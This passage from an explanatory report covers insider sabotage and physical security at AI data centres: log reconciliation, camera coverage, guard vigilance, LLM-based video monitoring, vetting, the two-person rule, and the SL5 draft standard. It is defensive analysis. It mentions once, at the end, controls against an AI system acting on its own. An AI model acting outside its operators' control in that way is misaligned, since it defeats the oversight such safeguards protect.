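In an illustrative case from the night in the table above, a cabinet sensor in hall 3 reports an opening at 02:10. No repair order exists, and the badge system shows the holders of badges 417 and 522 in the hall.

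So at least one record is wrong or incomplete, or someone opened the cabinet without authorisation. The owner has good reason to inspect the cabinet, save the video from that hour and keep a checkpoint from before 02:10. He should also speak to both badge holders while they still remember the night.

Neither of them necessarily opened the cabinet. The sensor may have given a false alarm, or someone else may have followed one of them in or used one of their badges. If one of them did open it, he may have been dealing with an urgent fault and forgotten the paperwork. Even if someone opened the cabinet, they may not have damaged anything.

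The earlier figures for false alarms and repairs suggest how cautious the owner should be. A site with 10,000 sensors had 10,000 false alarms a year, and staff opened machines for repair 7,300 times. If technicians forget to file the repair order 1% of the time, another 73 openings a year are unexplained. If there is one real act of tampering a year, any given unexplained report has about a one in 10,000 chance of being the real one.

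Another record can greatly change the estimated chance of tampering. Suppose the server's log shows that a cable came loose at 02:11. If every real opening of the cabinet involves a disconnection, but only one false alarm in 1,000 coincides with an unrelated one, about 10 false alarms, 73 forgotten repair orders and one act of tampering remain. The chance of tampering is now about one in 84. Most of the remaining cases are paperwork mistakes, which the owner can reduce by having the cabinet unlock only when a repair order is open.

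Microsoft keeps entry and exit records partly for this kind of reconciliation. AWS's *Data Center Controls* describes comparing physical and computer records "on an as-needed basis", which suggests that AWS does not compare them for every event. Routine comparison costs more, but a mismatch can prompt an investigation only if staff compare records before they suspect something.

Software can search for less obvious mismatches. In *Detecting Employee Leaks Using Badge and Network IP Traffic* (2009), Eberle, Holder and Graves searched a supplied set of badge and network records for an embassy employee who was leaking information, and found several departures from normal patterns. *Data-driven Model-based Detection of Malicious Insiders via Physical Access Logs* (2019), by Cheh's group, combines door records with a building's layout to look for suspicious movement. Neither approach would easily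 find a repair technician who tampers with a cabinet he was due to visit, because his movements would look normal.

### Signed reports from the hardware

Remote attestation, which some accelerators support, adds a record that the technician does not write. When an accelerator starts, it calculates a digest of its firmware, the built-in software that controls it, and signs the digest with a key held inside the chip. A verifier elsewhere checks the signature and compares the digest with those of approved firmware versions. The verifier also sends a new random number for the chip to include in its signed report, so that nobody can pass off an old report as current. Thiergart and colleagues want accelerators to support this without relying on the server that contains them, which an intruder may control.

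A valid report is good evidence that a particular chip started with approved firmware. It also helps staff check installed chips against the inventory. If a chip's identity differs from the one recorded for its slot, someone has replaced the original, and there should be a repair order giving the reason.

The report does not record physical events. If someone opens the cabinet, loosens a coolant pipe and closes the door, the report stays the same because the chip's identity and firmware have not changed. It also cannot show who was in the hall or whether someone altered the training data.

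### Clocks, retention and privacy

Comparing records requires clocks that agree. In the example, badge 522 was used to enter five minutes before the cabinet opened. If the door and cabinet clocks could each be wrong by up to four minutes, they could differ by as much as eight, so the holder of badge 522 may have arrived after the opening. Badge 417 was used to enter 22 minutes before the opening and to leave 21 minutes after it, so an eight-minute error would not put its holder's presence in doubt, though the badge record could be wrong. Setting every clock from one reliable source usually solves the problem, but the owner has to include door controllers and cameras that different contractors installed.

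Schneier and Kelsey describe a way to establish the order of some events without clocks. Each of two machines regularly records the other's latest digest in its own log. If an entry in the door log contains a digest from the cabinet log, every cabinet entry covered by that digest was written before that door entry. This also makes old entries harder to rewrite, because an intruder would need to change both logs.

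Owners also have to keep records long enough to investigate sabotage that is discovered late. Microsoft keeps surveillance video for at least 90 days unless local law requires something else. That is enough time to investigate an alarm the next morning, but not a part that fails six months after someone tampered with it. Badge records take up far less space than video, so owners can keep them longer. They can also save the video from around every unexplained door opening and delete the rest on schedule.

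Privacy law may limit how long a data centre operator keeps access records and audit logs. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, for example, requires organisations to keep personal data no longer than its purpose requires. Badge readings show when people arrive, how long their breaks last and whom they spend time with, and an employer could use them for much more than security. NIST guidance quoted by Thiergart and colleagues warns that using personnel records to look for insider threats raises serious privacy concerns, and recommends involving lawyers.

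Some of the designs make this conflict easier to manage. Schneier and Kelsey's design encrypts each type of entry with different keys, so a reviewer can be allowed to read records of cabinet openings but not of staff arrivals. Crosby and Wallach's log can delete old entries under an agreed rule and prove that it deleted no others.

### Administrators who control the log

An administrator who runs both the door system and its log is the hardest person to check. He may be able to keep an event out of the log or record a false one, and a hash chain would then protect the falsified log. Sending copies of the log elsewhere every minute stops him from altering entries later, but it does not correct entries that were false when recorded.

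AWS has separate teams run access control and access monitoring, which means that one dishonest administrator cannot hide a security event alone. AWS presents this as part of ensuring that no security event could go undetected, but separation cannot guarantee that, because two people can conspire and both teams may depend on the same faulty sensor. A small company without two such teams could have a customer or an outside security firm hold the digests and receive the cabinet alarms directly. Whoever receives them also has to read them, and many organisations collect more records than anyone reviews.

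## Blind spots in surveillance

Cameras can capture some things that access records miss, such as who followed whom through a door, but they have gaps too. A blind spot is a place, a time or a kind of act that no working safeguard covers, or for which nobody reviews the records. There are five kinds, and each needs a different remedy.

| Kind | Example | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Place | A row of racks hides an aisle from the camera | Another viewpoint |
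| Time | A camera fails, or guards change shifts | Overlapping cameras and shifts |
| Meaning | The picture shows a technician at a rack, but not whether anyone authorised the work | A repair order to compare with the picture |
| Review | A camera records an act and nobody watches the footage | Less footage to watch, and regular tests of the people watching |
| Organisation | Three departments each know one part of what happened | One person who receives all three reports |

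### How many viewpoints a hall needs

In 1973 the mathematician Victor Klee asked how many guards an art gallery needs if they stand still and must together see the whole floor. Václav Chvátal proved that a floor plan with *n* corners never needs more than *n*/3, rounded down. Steve Fisk later found a simpler proof:

1. Divide the floor into triangles by drawing straight lines between corners.
2. Colour every corner red, blue or green so that each triangle has one corner of each colour. This is always possible if the floor has no obstacles.
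3. Put a guard at every corner of the rarest colour. Each triangle has one such corner, from which the guard can see all of it, and the rarest colour has at most a third of the corners.

Racks are obstacles. With *h* of them, and *n* now including their corners, the limit is (*n* + *h*)/3, again rounded down. An illustrative rectangular hall with 20 rectangular rows of racks has 4 + (20 × 4) = 84 corners, so the limit is

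$$\left\lfloor \frac{84 + 20}{3} \right\rfloor = 34$$

Thirty-four viewpoints are enough for any arrangement of the 20 rows. If the rows are parallel and a corridor runs along each end, 21 are enough, one for each aisle, as long as some are at each end of the hall.

The theorem assumes that a viewpoint sees in every direction and at any distance. A real camera has a limited angle and loses detail with distance, so a hall may need more cameras than viewpoints. A camera that covers the floor can also miss what a technician's hands are doing inside a cabinet, because his body and the cabinet door block the view. Door switches and seals on the cabinets are usually cheaper than another camera.

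### Outages and shift changes

A camera that is down 1% of the time is off for about 88 hours a year. If 21 cameras are each down that often and fail independently, at least one is off 19% of the time, or roughly four and a half hours a day.

A second camera at the other end of each aisle would reduce the time an aisle is unseen from 88 hours a year to less than one. But if both cameras depend on the same network switch, they will often fail together, and the reduction will be much smaller.

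Shift changes can matter more than faulty cameras. If guards at a hypothetical site spent 10 minutes on each of three daily handovers and nobody watched the screens meanwhile, the site would go unwatched for about 183 hours a year. A simple remedy is for the next guard to start 10 minutes before the last one leaves.

### What a picture leaves out

Even a sharp picture of a technician at an open cabinet may not show whether he is repairing the server or damaging it. France encountered a similar problem around the 2024 Olympic and Paralympic Games, when transport operators and police tested software that scanned live video for events such as intrusions and abandoned objects.

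According to the official evaluation, available on the public information site Vie publique, maintenance workers set off alerts by entering areas closed to the public. The software was set to report anyone in those areas, so it had worked correctly, but the alerts were useless to the operators. The evaluators distinguish these "operational" false positives from technical ones, in which the software misreads the image.

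France's national railway, SNCF, received 270 alerts about abandoned objects. Of these, 168 were technical errors, most often because the software misclassified station furniture as luggage. Among the 102 correct detections, 81 were of cleaning equipment. SNCF considered only 21 alerts relevant, or about 8% of the total.

Better cameras alone would not distinguish sabotage from authorised work, because many authorised people handle equipment in a data hall. Checking camera footage against repair orders would remove many useless alerts, but it would not detect a technician who has a valid order for cabinet 12 and does something else inside it.

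### How well people watch screens

If the illustrative hall has two cameras in each of its 21 aisles, they record 1,008 hours of video a day. Having one guard per screen would require 126 eight-hour shifts a day, so each guard has to watch many screens or look only at selected footage.

Näsholm, Rohlfing and Sauer (2014), in *Pirate Stealth or Inattentional Blindness?*, tested how much a viewer misses on a single screen. They showed security footage of an alley to 87 civilians and 84 infantry personnel who regularly monitored such footage, and asked them to describe aloud anything suspicious. While four people in the foreground quarrelled, traded drugs and stole a bicycle, a woman behind them either put down a suspicious parcel or walked through dressed as a pirate.

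| Unexpected event | Missed, strict count | Missed, lenient count |
|---|---|---|
| Woman leaves a parcel | 55% | 24% |
| Woman dressed as a pirate | 79% | 54% |

The strict count required viewers to give a correct description when the researchers questioned them afterwards, while the lenient count accepted any mention of a person in the background. Neither experience nor watching for 43 minutes instead of two made a significant difference.

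In a pilot test, 20 people knew in advance which figure to look for, and all of them saw her. Guards may therefore do better with a short list of specific things to look for than with a general instruction to watch for trouble. A guard dealing with an incident in one aisle also should not be the only person watching the other aisles.

A data hall at night is much quieter than the alley, so guards there have less to distract them. But the viewers in the experiment had one clear picture and expected something suspicious, while a guard may watch for years without seeing any sabotage. Näsholm and colleagues cite a simulated luggage-screening experiment in which people missed 7% of targets when half the bags contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did, which is still far more often than sabotage occurs.

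Long periods of watching may worsen these blind spots. People detect less as time passes, a finding that *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) traces to laboratory studies that began in 1948. *Neural signatures of vigilance decrements predict behavioural errors before they occur* describes two competing explanations: the effort of paying attention exhausts people, or boredom makes their minds wander. Rest would help if the cause is exhaustion, but more varied work might be better if it is boredom.

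Much less evidence comes from real workplaces. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* counts 608 studies of the effect in a medical database but only four on real monitoring work. Of the two on radar operators, one found a decline after 30 to 45 minutes and the other found none among 16 operators. Frequent breaks are a reasonable precaution, but nobody has shown how much they would improve security at a data centre.

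Managers can make suspicious events less rare by staging them. Staff could perform harmless acts that look unauthorised, such as opening an empty cabinet without a repair order, at unannounced times and record whether the guards notice. Managers can also use the records to estimate how often guards miss such acts. If the guards notice 14 of 20, their estimated miss rate is 30%, though with so few tests the true rate could plausibly be from 12% to 54%.

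### What automated video analysis adds

Recent tests of general-purpose AI models on surveillance video are discouraging, although software's attention does not lapse as a person's does. In *Are Multimodal LLMs Ready for Surveillance?*, Yao, Danesh Pazho and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small Google model, whether short surveillance clips showed abnormal behaviour. On one set of videos, the model found at most 18% of the abnormal clips with general instructions and at most 53% with instructions that named the events to look for. In the 53% result, 81% of the clips it flagged were abnormal. It did worse on a second set of videos. Larger or newer models might do better.

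*PaSBench-Video* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 481 videos that end in an accident and 259 safe ones. On the strictest measure, a model's first warning had to identify the right cause and come after the danger became visible but at least a second before the accident. No model succeeded on more than 20.0% of the videos. The models that detected more dangers also raised more false alarms, and those with high detection rates gave warnings on most of the safe videos.

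The models raised alarms most indiscriminately in driving videos, where ordinary and dangerous scenes look alike. Sabotage during a repair would be hard to detect for the same reason. But the videos provide no direct evidence about sabotage, because Zhao and colleagues excluded deliberately staged hazards.

Even a low error rate produces many false alarms. If software divides the video from 21 cameras into three-second clips, it classifies about 605,000 clips a day. If it wrongly flags one ordinary clip in 1,000, it would raise about 600 false alarms a day.

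Software is better at simpler tasks. The French evaluation found it broadly satisfactory at detecting people in closed areas, uneven with abandoned objects and very poor at recognising the start of a fire. It generally worked better in enclosed spaces such as corridors than outdoors, which is encouraging for data halls. Alerting guards when someone is in an aisle with no open repair order is a more realistic use of the software than asking it to recognise sabotage.

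The French operators rarely measured how many events the software missed, because people would have had to watch the same video. The evaluators had wanted staff to stage events and see whether the software reacted. They also noted that a knock, a deliberate act or maintenance can move a camera, which then films the wrong area and causes false alarms and missed events. Staff can find this by regularly comparing each camera's view with a reference picture.

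The French Senate judged the trial's results too limited to justify either keeping or abandoning the technology. A data centre owner who buys such software would need to test it locally before relying on it.

### When each department sees one part

Katie Barnett and Gavin Wilson, directors at the UK security consultancy Toro Solutions, describe three events that different teams might treat separately: someone compromises a contractor's computer account, a drone appears near the site, and a stranger takes an interest in the site's supporting infrastructure. They point out that these events may be unrelated or may be stages of one operation.

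Suppose the chance that someone is preparing an attack is one in 10,000, and each of three events is ten times as likely if someone is. A team that knows of only one event should put the chance of an attack being prepared at about 0.1%. Someone who knows of all three should put it at about 9%, which could justify extra guards for a few days. These figures are illustrative and assume that the events are independent if there is no attack.

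Barnett and Wilson recommend exercises in which security, facilities and IT staff must work out together whether a protest, a drone sighting and a malfunctioning control system are connected. These exercises can also reveal that nobody knows who is in charge. Their firm sells security advice, but the weakness they describe is common because many owners put different people in charge of buildings and computers.

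### Why another layer may not help

Owners often add safeguards in the hope that one will catch what another misses. If three independent layers each miss 20% of acts, together they miss only 0.2³, or 0.8%. But if a share *c* of acts falls in a gap common to every layer, and each of *k* layers misses a share *m* of the rest, the total share missed is

$$M = c + (1 - c)\,m^k$$

| Illustrative arrangement | Acts missed |
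|---|---|
| Three layers, no shared gap | 0.8% |
| Three layers, 10% of acts in a shared gap | 10.7% |
| The same, with a fourth layer that has the same gap | 10.1% |
| Three layers, each missing 10% outside the gap instead of 20% | 10.1% |
| Three layers, shared gap reduced to 5% | 5.8% |

With a 10% shared gap, a fourth layer or much better equipment barely reduces the number of missed acts, while halving the gap nearly halves that number. The owner should therefore look for causes that could disable or mislead several safeguards at once. Cameras, badge readers and cabinet sensors may share a power supply or network, or one contractor may maintain them all. During planned maintenance, with extra guards present, staff can switch off each power supply in turn and list what stops working.

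An insider who knows about a shared gap can choose to act there, so a gap that contains 10% of ordinary activity may contain nearly all of the sabotage.

### Do blind spots defeat protection against insiders?

That possibility leads to a more general argument:

1. Insiders can pass the barriers, so protection against them depends on observation.
2. Observation is always incomplete.
3. Insiders can learn where the gaps are.
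4. A determined insider can therefore act unobserved, and the protection fails.

Spare parts and a second site limit the damage from sabotage whether or not anyone sees the saboteur. Observation is still important because someone has to identify the saboteur to stop him from doing it again.

Gaps in surveillance are unavoidable, but many are harmless. A saboteur needs a gap that contains something worth damaging and lasts long enough to damage it. If cameras cover everything except two corners of a hall, the owner can keep critical equipment out of those corners or fit sensors there. Partial coverage is useful because it leaves fewer places to protect by other means.

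The claim that insiders can learn the gaps is true of fixed cameras and regular patrols. Random checks are different, because even someone who knows the policy cannot predict the next visit. If guards visit a gap at random, once an hour on average, the chance that one arrives during a 20-minute act is

$$1 - e^{-20/60} \approx 0.28$$

If patrols came exactly on the hour, an insider could count on nearly 60 minutes between them. If they came at random times but still averaged one an hour, and his plan needed five separate 20-minute visits, the chance of a patrol coinciding with at least one visit would be about 81%. The guard would also have to recognise that something was wrong.

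A 28% chance of discovery may be enough to deter. If an insider gains *G* by succeeding and loses *L* by being caught, and compares only these two outcomes, he should give up when the chance of discovery exceeds

$$\frac{G}{G + L}$$

If a saboteur would lose four times as much by being caught as he would gain by getting away with it, a chance of being caught above 20% should deter him. But deterrence depends on what he believes the chance is, so a visible camera that has stopped working might deter him more than a hidden one that works. Deterrence is also weaker against someone who acts on impulse, whose family a gang is threatening, or who expects to be caught and accepts it.

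Keeping the camera layout secret helps against newcomers and outsiders. It helps less against a technician who has worked in the hall for two years and can see the cameras, and a former employee cannot be made to forget the layout. Too much secrecy also stops honest staff from reporting that a new rack has blocked a camera's view. Owners can restrict the full plan to a few people but should still design the system as though an insider had seen it. Random check times are easier to keep secret because staff can choose new ones every day.

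Observation therefore cannot guarantee protection, particularly against someone willing to be caught. It may still protect in most cases, since even a well-informed insider may face unpredictable checks and have only a few places to act. When Doel 4's operator added cameras after the 2014 sabotage, it could reasonably expect them to make a repeat harder, even if they could not record everything.

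### Continuity of knowledge

Nuclear inspectors have long dealt with gaps in observation. The IAEA checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, but its inspectors cannot watch every site all the time. They measure the material, then use seals, cameras and repeated visits to establish that nobody has moved it since. Inspectors call this unbroken record "continuity of knowledge". *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, cites the agency's use of more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and 400 radiation and other sensors worldwide.

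Later images cannot restore a surveillance record that has been interrupted for too long. Financial Express' *Where is Iran's enriched uranium?* explains that nuclear inspectors lose continuity of knowledge when they can no longer verify where material has gone or what condition it is in. By November 2025, after the Israeli and US strikes that June, the IAEA reported that it had lost this continuity for the uranium Iran had previously declared at the affected sites, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile* (2025).

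A year later, IAEA inspectors still could not verify the location of 440.9 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* quotes the agency as "not able to conclude that there has been no diversion". The IAEA can no longer rule out that Iran diverted the uranium, but it does not claim that Iran did so.

A data centre owner can treat a gap in surveillance the same way. If the only camera in a spare-parts store is off for six hours, the owner can no longer rule out tampering. Staff should then recount the parts and check their seals and serial numbers before using any. If each cabinet took 10 minutes, checking an aisle of 25 would take about four hours. Avoiding that work is another reason to install a second camera.

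After a gap in surveillance, inspectors can measure uranium again, but they can recheck computers less reliably because an altered accelerator may look normal and pass its tests. At ByteDance, standard stress tests missed more than 60% of GPUs with ordinary defects. If the most critical hardware went unobserved, it may be safer to replace it, or to keep it out of important training runs until an expert has examined it.

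### Entrances that two parties watch

Portal monitoring, which has been used in arms control, reduces the area to watch by concentrating on the entrances. Under a treaty signed in 1987, US inspectors watched the gates of a Soviet missile plant at Votkinsk and Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah, so neither side had to observe everything that happened inside.

Scher and Thiergart propose inspections for AI data centres with a similar aim, to ensure that declared chips do not leave unnoticed. Inspectors would first locate the chips by visiting data centres or monitoring chip factories, and would then watch them continuously. Cameras at the entrances could do some of this monitoring.

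Monitoring a building's entrances works only if inspectors know about all of them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes that inspectors check a building against its declared design, as the IAEA does, so that they could find a hidden room full of accelerators. It also recommends cameras to protect the other monitoring equipment from tampering.

An owner can use the same method to account for parts:

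$$\text{parts inside now} = \text{parts inside before} + \text{parts in} - \text{parts out}$$

Suppose a technician brings three new power supplies into the hall, installs two and carries out the two he replaced. The third new one should still be inside. If staff cannot find it, he may have forgotten to record where he put it, or he may have installed it in a machine he was not supposed to open. Checking what people carry in and out can also reveal an unrecorded device that someone tried to bring in.

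Like searches at the exit, portals are much better at stopping theft than sabotage. A saboteur may need only a tool he uses every day, and a remote attacker does not pass through a portal. An owner worried about sabotage would still need to watch the equipment.

Joint monitoring helps against dishonest administrators. If the data centre's owner and its largest tenant each receive the video directly, neither can secretly delete a scene from both copies. They would have to agree in advance who may view the footage and what to do if the copies differ.

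### Objections from staff and tenants

Staff may object that continuous filming intrudes on them even more than badge records do. The footage may show that someone is ill, and a manager could use it to discipline slow workers or identify union organisers. Heavy surveillance might also increase the risk of sabotage by making staff resentful, though there is little evidence on how often this happens.

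Owners can address some of this by filming cabinets and entrances but not break rooms, and by agreeing with staff representatives that managers may not use the footage to measure performance. They can also delete footage quickly unless it shows an unexplained event. During the French trial, the Paris transport operator RATP kept video for only 24 hours. A data centre would usually need to keep it longer, because staff may discover sabotage weeks after it happened.

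Software can also hide people's identities. Yao and colleagues explain that some systems reduce each person to a moving stick figure. *Guided Zero-Shot Anomaly Explanation for Anonymized Crowd Video Monitoring* (2026) describes a system that conceals people's whole bodies and uses a fast detector to find unusual events. It uses a larger AI model only to explain what the detector has found, which saves computing time.

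The French software sometimes missed abandoned bags because it could not identify individuals, and so could not tell a bag's owner from a stranger standing nearby. In a data hall with only two people on shift, a stick figure may not be anonymous, since the roster gives their names. A reasonable compromise is for guards to watch the anonymised picture while the data centre's owner keeps an encrypted original, which investigators may open only after an unexplained event. Staff would still have to trust the owner to follow that rule, or ask for an independent person to hold the key.

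A company that rents part of a data centre may refuse to have its hardware filmed because the pictures could reveal how many accelerators it has, how it connects them or when it installs a new system. Competitors and foreign governments would value this information, and someone might steal it from the video system.

The owner can usually film the entrance to the tenant's area without seeing into the cabinets. The tenant can run its own cameras inside, keep the footage and send the owner only the alarms. If an alarm goes off, someone approved by both sides can inspect the equipment. The draft AI treaty proposes monitoring power, heat and network traffic from outside the chips. The owner could tell from these measurements that something had stopped or changed without seeing the hardware, though a tenant might reasonably worry that they reveal when it is training a model.

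This still leaves the owner dependent on the tenant's honesty and competence. If the tenant ignores an alarm, or one of its technicians tampers with a shared coolant pipe, other customers may suffer. The owner can reduce that risk by keeping pumps, valves and electrical panels outside private areas, so its cameras can cover them without filming the tenant's machines.

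## Vetting, the two-person rule and the standards that require them

Cameras and logs record what people do inside a data centre. The owner can also decide whom to let in and whether anyone may work there alone. Vetting means checking someone's past and reliability before giving them access. Most large employers do some vetting, but there is little evidence that it identifies future saboteurs.

### Do background checks predict sabotage?

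A typical check confirms an applicant's identity and previous jobs and looks for a criminal record. In 2005 the US Secret Service and Carnegie Mellon University published a study of 49 insiders who had sabotaged computer systems in critical infrastructure. About 30% of them had an arrest record, but a later study estimated that police arrest about 30% of Americans by the age of 23. If saboteurs are no more likely than other people to have an arrest record, the likelihood ratio is 1, and the record doesn't help the employer predict sabotage.

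The comparison is rough, because people who get jobs in critical infrastructure are not a random sample of Americans. The type of offence also matters. The Akhters' hacking convictions were far more relevant to a job with government databases than an old arrest for drunkenness would have been.

When very few people are willing to commit sabotage or another serious betrayal, even a fairly accurate test is a poor way to identify them. In 2003 the US National Research Council illustrated this for the polygraph with a hypothetical group of 10,000 employees that included 10 spies.

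| Setting of the test | Spies who fail | Innocent people who fail | Spies among those who pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 8 of 10 | 1,598 | About 1 in 4,200 |
| Lenient | 2 of 10 | 39 | About 1 in 1,250 |

The strict test makes the remaining workforce about four times safer, but the employer has to turn away 16% of its staff, almost all of them innocent. The same problem affects any check that looks for a rare kind of person using common characteristics, such as debt or a quarrel with a former manager. US law also forbids most private employers from using polygraphs.

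Vetting also covers a person's history only up to the day the check ends. The worker at Doel who left to fight in Syria had passed his vetting. Repeating the check helps, but if an employer does so every 18 months, a change that happens at a random time goes unexamined for nine months on average.

Background checks are still worth doing because they are cheap and can reveal a false identity or a conviction directly relevant to the job. But passing one is not enough reason to leave someone alone with critical equipment.

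### Escorts, separate duties and leavers

Escorts let people who have not passed vetting enter for a particular job, but escorting is labour-intensive. If 30 visiting technicians a day each need an escort for four hours (illustrative figures), the site needs 15 eight-hour escort shifts a day. Managers will be tempted to assign several visitors to one escort, or to approve regular visitors with little checking.

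Separation of duties divides a task so that no one person controls all of it. One engineer might request a new pump, a manager approve it, a storekeeper issue it and a second engineer test it after installation. A lone saboteur would then have to deceive several people, who may notice if their records disagree. The manager's approval adds no protection if the manager approves everything without reading it.

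Software can also enforce a two-person rule. A system can split a secret key into two parts, neither of which reveals anything about the key, and give each part to a different person. A dangerous command then works only when both people supply their parts.

Removing access sounds simpler than it is. Suppose a technician has six ways in, including a badge, a key and a remote login, and staff cancel each one correctly 98% of the time when someone leaves. If the mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one way in stays open is

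$$1 - 0.98^6 \approx 0.11$$

As an illustration, at a site with 500 departures a year, about 57 people would keep some access after leaving. A single list of all the access each employee and contractor holds prevents many such mistakes.

CIP-004, a US security standard for electricity companies, gives them 24 hours to remove a dismissed worker's physical and remote access to important control systems. Prosecutors say Muneeb Akhter did his damage in about an hour, so a company could meet the limit and still suffer the same loss. It should cancel access before or during the dismissal meeting.

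A login to a cooling system can be enough to cause damage. *Managing Foreign-Adversary Risk in Critical Systems* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale's advice to data centre developers, reports that in October 2026 attackers compromised refrigeration controllers at hundreds of French supermarkets and raised the temperature until the shops had to throw food away. The attackers may not have been former staff, but a former contractor whose login still worked would start with the same access.

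### The arithmetic of the two-person rule

The two-person rule requires two authorised people to be present for a sensitive task or in a sensitive area. Suppose one worker in 1,000 is hostile and the owner pairs people at random. This figure is illustrative. The chance that both members of a pair are hostile is

$$0.001^2 = 0.000001$$

or one in a million. That number makes the rule look extraordinarily strong, but it describes only one way in which the rule can fail. The chance that exactly one member is hostile is

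$$2 \times 0.001 \times 0.999 \approx 0.002$$

or one in 500. In those pairs, everything depends on the honest partner. If *p* is the share of hostile workers and *s* is the chance that an honest partner notices the sabotage and stops it, the share of pairs in which sabotage could succeed is

$$F = p^2 + 2p(1 - p)(1 - s)$$

| Chance that the honest partner stops it | Pairs in which sabotage could succeed |
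|---|---|
| 100% | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 99% | About 1 in 48,000 |
| 90% | About 1 in 5,000 |
| 50% | About 1 in 1,000 |

If one person in 1,000 is hostile, a pair is about twice as likely as a lone worker to include a saboteur. If the other person notices sabotage only half the time, the two-person rule leaves the chance of undetected sabotage at about one in 1,000, the same as for someone working alone. Scott Sagan made a similar point about nuclear guards in 2004. He argued that each extra guard is also a potential insider threat, and that guards may relax because they expect their colleagues to do the work.

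The calculation slightly understates the rule's benefit, because it ignores deterrence and the fact that a saboteur caught by a partner does not get another try. It still shows that effort is well spent on raising *s*, since an increase from 50% to 90% cuts the risk by a factor of five. An owner can raise *s* by choosing partners who understand the equipment, giving one of them no task except to watch, and occasionally staging a harmless breach to see whether the watcher reports it.

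### Chosen partners, recruits and emergencies

The one-in-a-million figure holds only if staff are paired at random. If they choose their own partners, two saboteurs who know each other can work together. The Akhters were brothers, and employees often recommend friends for jobs, so hostile workers may well join in pairs.

Random pairing is also weaker within a small team. Suppose two hostile people work on the same shift of 40. On any given day, the chance that the draw pairs them is one in 39. Over 20 shifts it is

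$$1 - \left(\frac{38}{39}\right)^{20} \approx 0.41$$

and over a year of 250 shifts they are almost certain to work together at some point. They can't choose the day, which makes planning harder, especially if managers announce the pairs only when the shift begins. Drawing partners from different teams or employers would help more.

A saboteur can also recruit his partner. If 5% of honest workers would agree to help when asked, both members could be hostile in one pair in 10,000, a hundred times the original figure. But if half of those who refuse report the approach, a saboteur has a 47.5% chance of exposure each time he asks. An owner can raise that chance by making reporting easy and taking reports seriously. Coercion is harder to guard against, since a gang can threaten both partners at once, as in the Northern Bank robbery.

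The two-person rule may have to be suspended in an emergency. If one technician collapses or a coolant pipe bursts, nobody should wait outside for a second authorised person. The exception might apply for only a few hours a year, but an insider could wait for an emergency or cause one. The owner should let people act, record who entered, and afterwards treat the period as a gap in surveillance and inspect the equipment. It should also decide in advance who can admit outside responders, a question that Police1's *Protecting America's data centers is becoming a local policing challenge* raises on behalf of local police.

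Airlines have tried a version of the two-person rule. In March 2015 a Germanwings co-pilot who had concealed a serious mental illness from his employer locked his captain out of the cockpit and crashed the aircraft, killing all 150 people aboard. Within days, European regulators recommended that two crew members be in the cockpit at all times. They relaxed the advice the following year, and German airlines dropped the practice in 2017, arguing that it had not made flying safer and that it meant opening the cockpit door more often. The second person was usually a flight attendant, who might not have recognised a dangerous control input. The airlines' argument is not conclusive, because an attendant could still have opened the door for the captain, but a second person does bring new risks as well as protection.

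### RAND's five security levels

An owner deciding how to combine these measures needs some idea of the attacker it is preparing for. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), which drew on interviews with 32 experts, provides the most widely used scale for this. Each level describes the strongest attacker that a company could probably keep from stealing a model's weights, which are the parameters that the model learns in training. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model.

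| Security level | Attacker | Rough scale of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional looking for an easy target | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicate or insider | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state agency, in a routine operation | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
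| SL5 | Leading state agency, in a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

RAND's security levels are a poor guide to protection against sabotage, because its study covered only the theft or copying of weights and expressly excluded threats to a model's integrity and availability. A company could in principle reach SL5 against theft while only a chain-link fence protected its power transformers. RAND's attacker budgets can also mislead, because a cheap drone or a disgruntled painter can do damage that a thief with the same budget could not.

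A later RAND report extends the scale to algorithmic insights, the techniques behind AI progress. These are harder to protect than weights because they are partly in people's heads, so personnel security matters more.

### The SL5 Task Force's draft standard

The SL5 Task Force is a non-profit effort to work out what SL5 would require in practice. Its leader, Lisa Thiergart, runs it with Philip Reiner, chief executive of the Institute for Security and Technology (IST). IST's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* lists a roadmap and working prototypes among the group's planned products. In March 2026 the task force published version 0.1 of its standard, which mainly covers measures that take years to prepare. It wants AI companies to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to.

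Thiergart and colleagues assume the strongest attacker RAND describes, but they aim to protect the integrity and availability of models as well as their secrecy. Their central idea is the Red Zone, an area that may contain protected models or other secrets. Its walls, floor and ceiling must form a continuous barrier that openings for pipes and cables do not weaken. They forbid wireless devices in the zone, and they forbid windows unless safety codes require them. Every entrance and exit has a double-door vestibule where people must prove their identity in more than one way.

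Many of these rules come from ICD 705, the US intelligence agencies' directive on rooms for highly classified information. It also sets the alarm response times of 5 minutes for rooms where secret material is accessible and 15 minutes for rooms where staff lock it in approved containers when they leave. Those times make sense for documents, which staff can lock away overnight, but accelerators can't be stored in a safe while they are running.

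The draft grades staff by sensitivity level, from SenL-1 to SenL-5. Everyone completes a long disclosure form modelled on the one for US government clearances. From SenL-3 up, staff must also report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs. At SenL-4 and SenL-5, the employer also interviews the person and their references. The employer repeats the screening every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest, and monitors staff more closely at higher levels. It can suspend someone's access if signs of risk emerge between screenings.

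Only people with SenL-5 may enter a Red Zone unescorted. Everyone else, including SenL-4 staff and suppliers' technicians, needs a SenL-5 escort throughout, and the site logs everything they do. Two authorised people must be present at all times, which takes 17,520 hours of work a year for one area, or about ten full-time employees. Particularly sensitive commands need approval from two people, and the guidance that the draft builds on suggests rotating the approvers to make collusion harder.

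The draft requires a company to follow one subset of the rules in ICD 705 if it is mainly concerned with theft of models and encryption keys, and may require a different subset if it also wants to prevent sabotage, theft of research ideas or an AI system acting on its own. The company has to decide which of these threats to address before construction starts, since walls and pipe openings are hard to change later.

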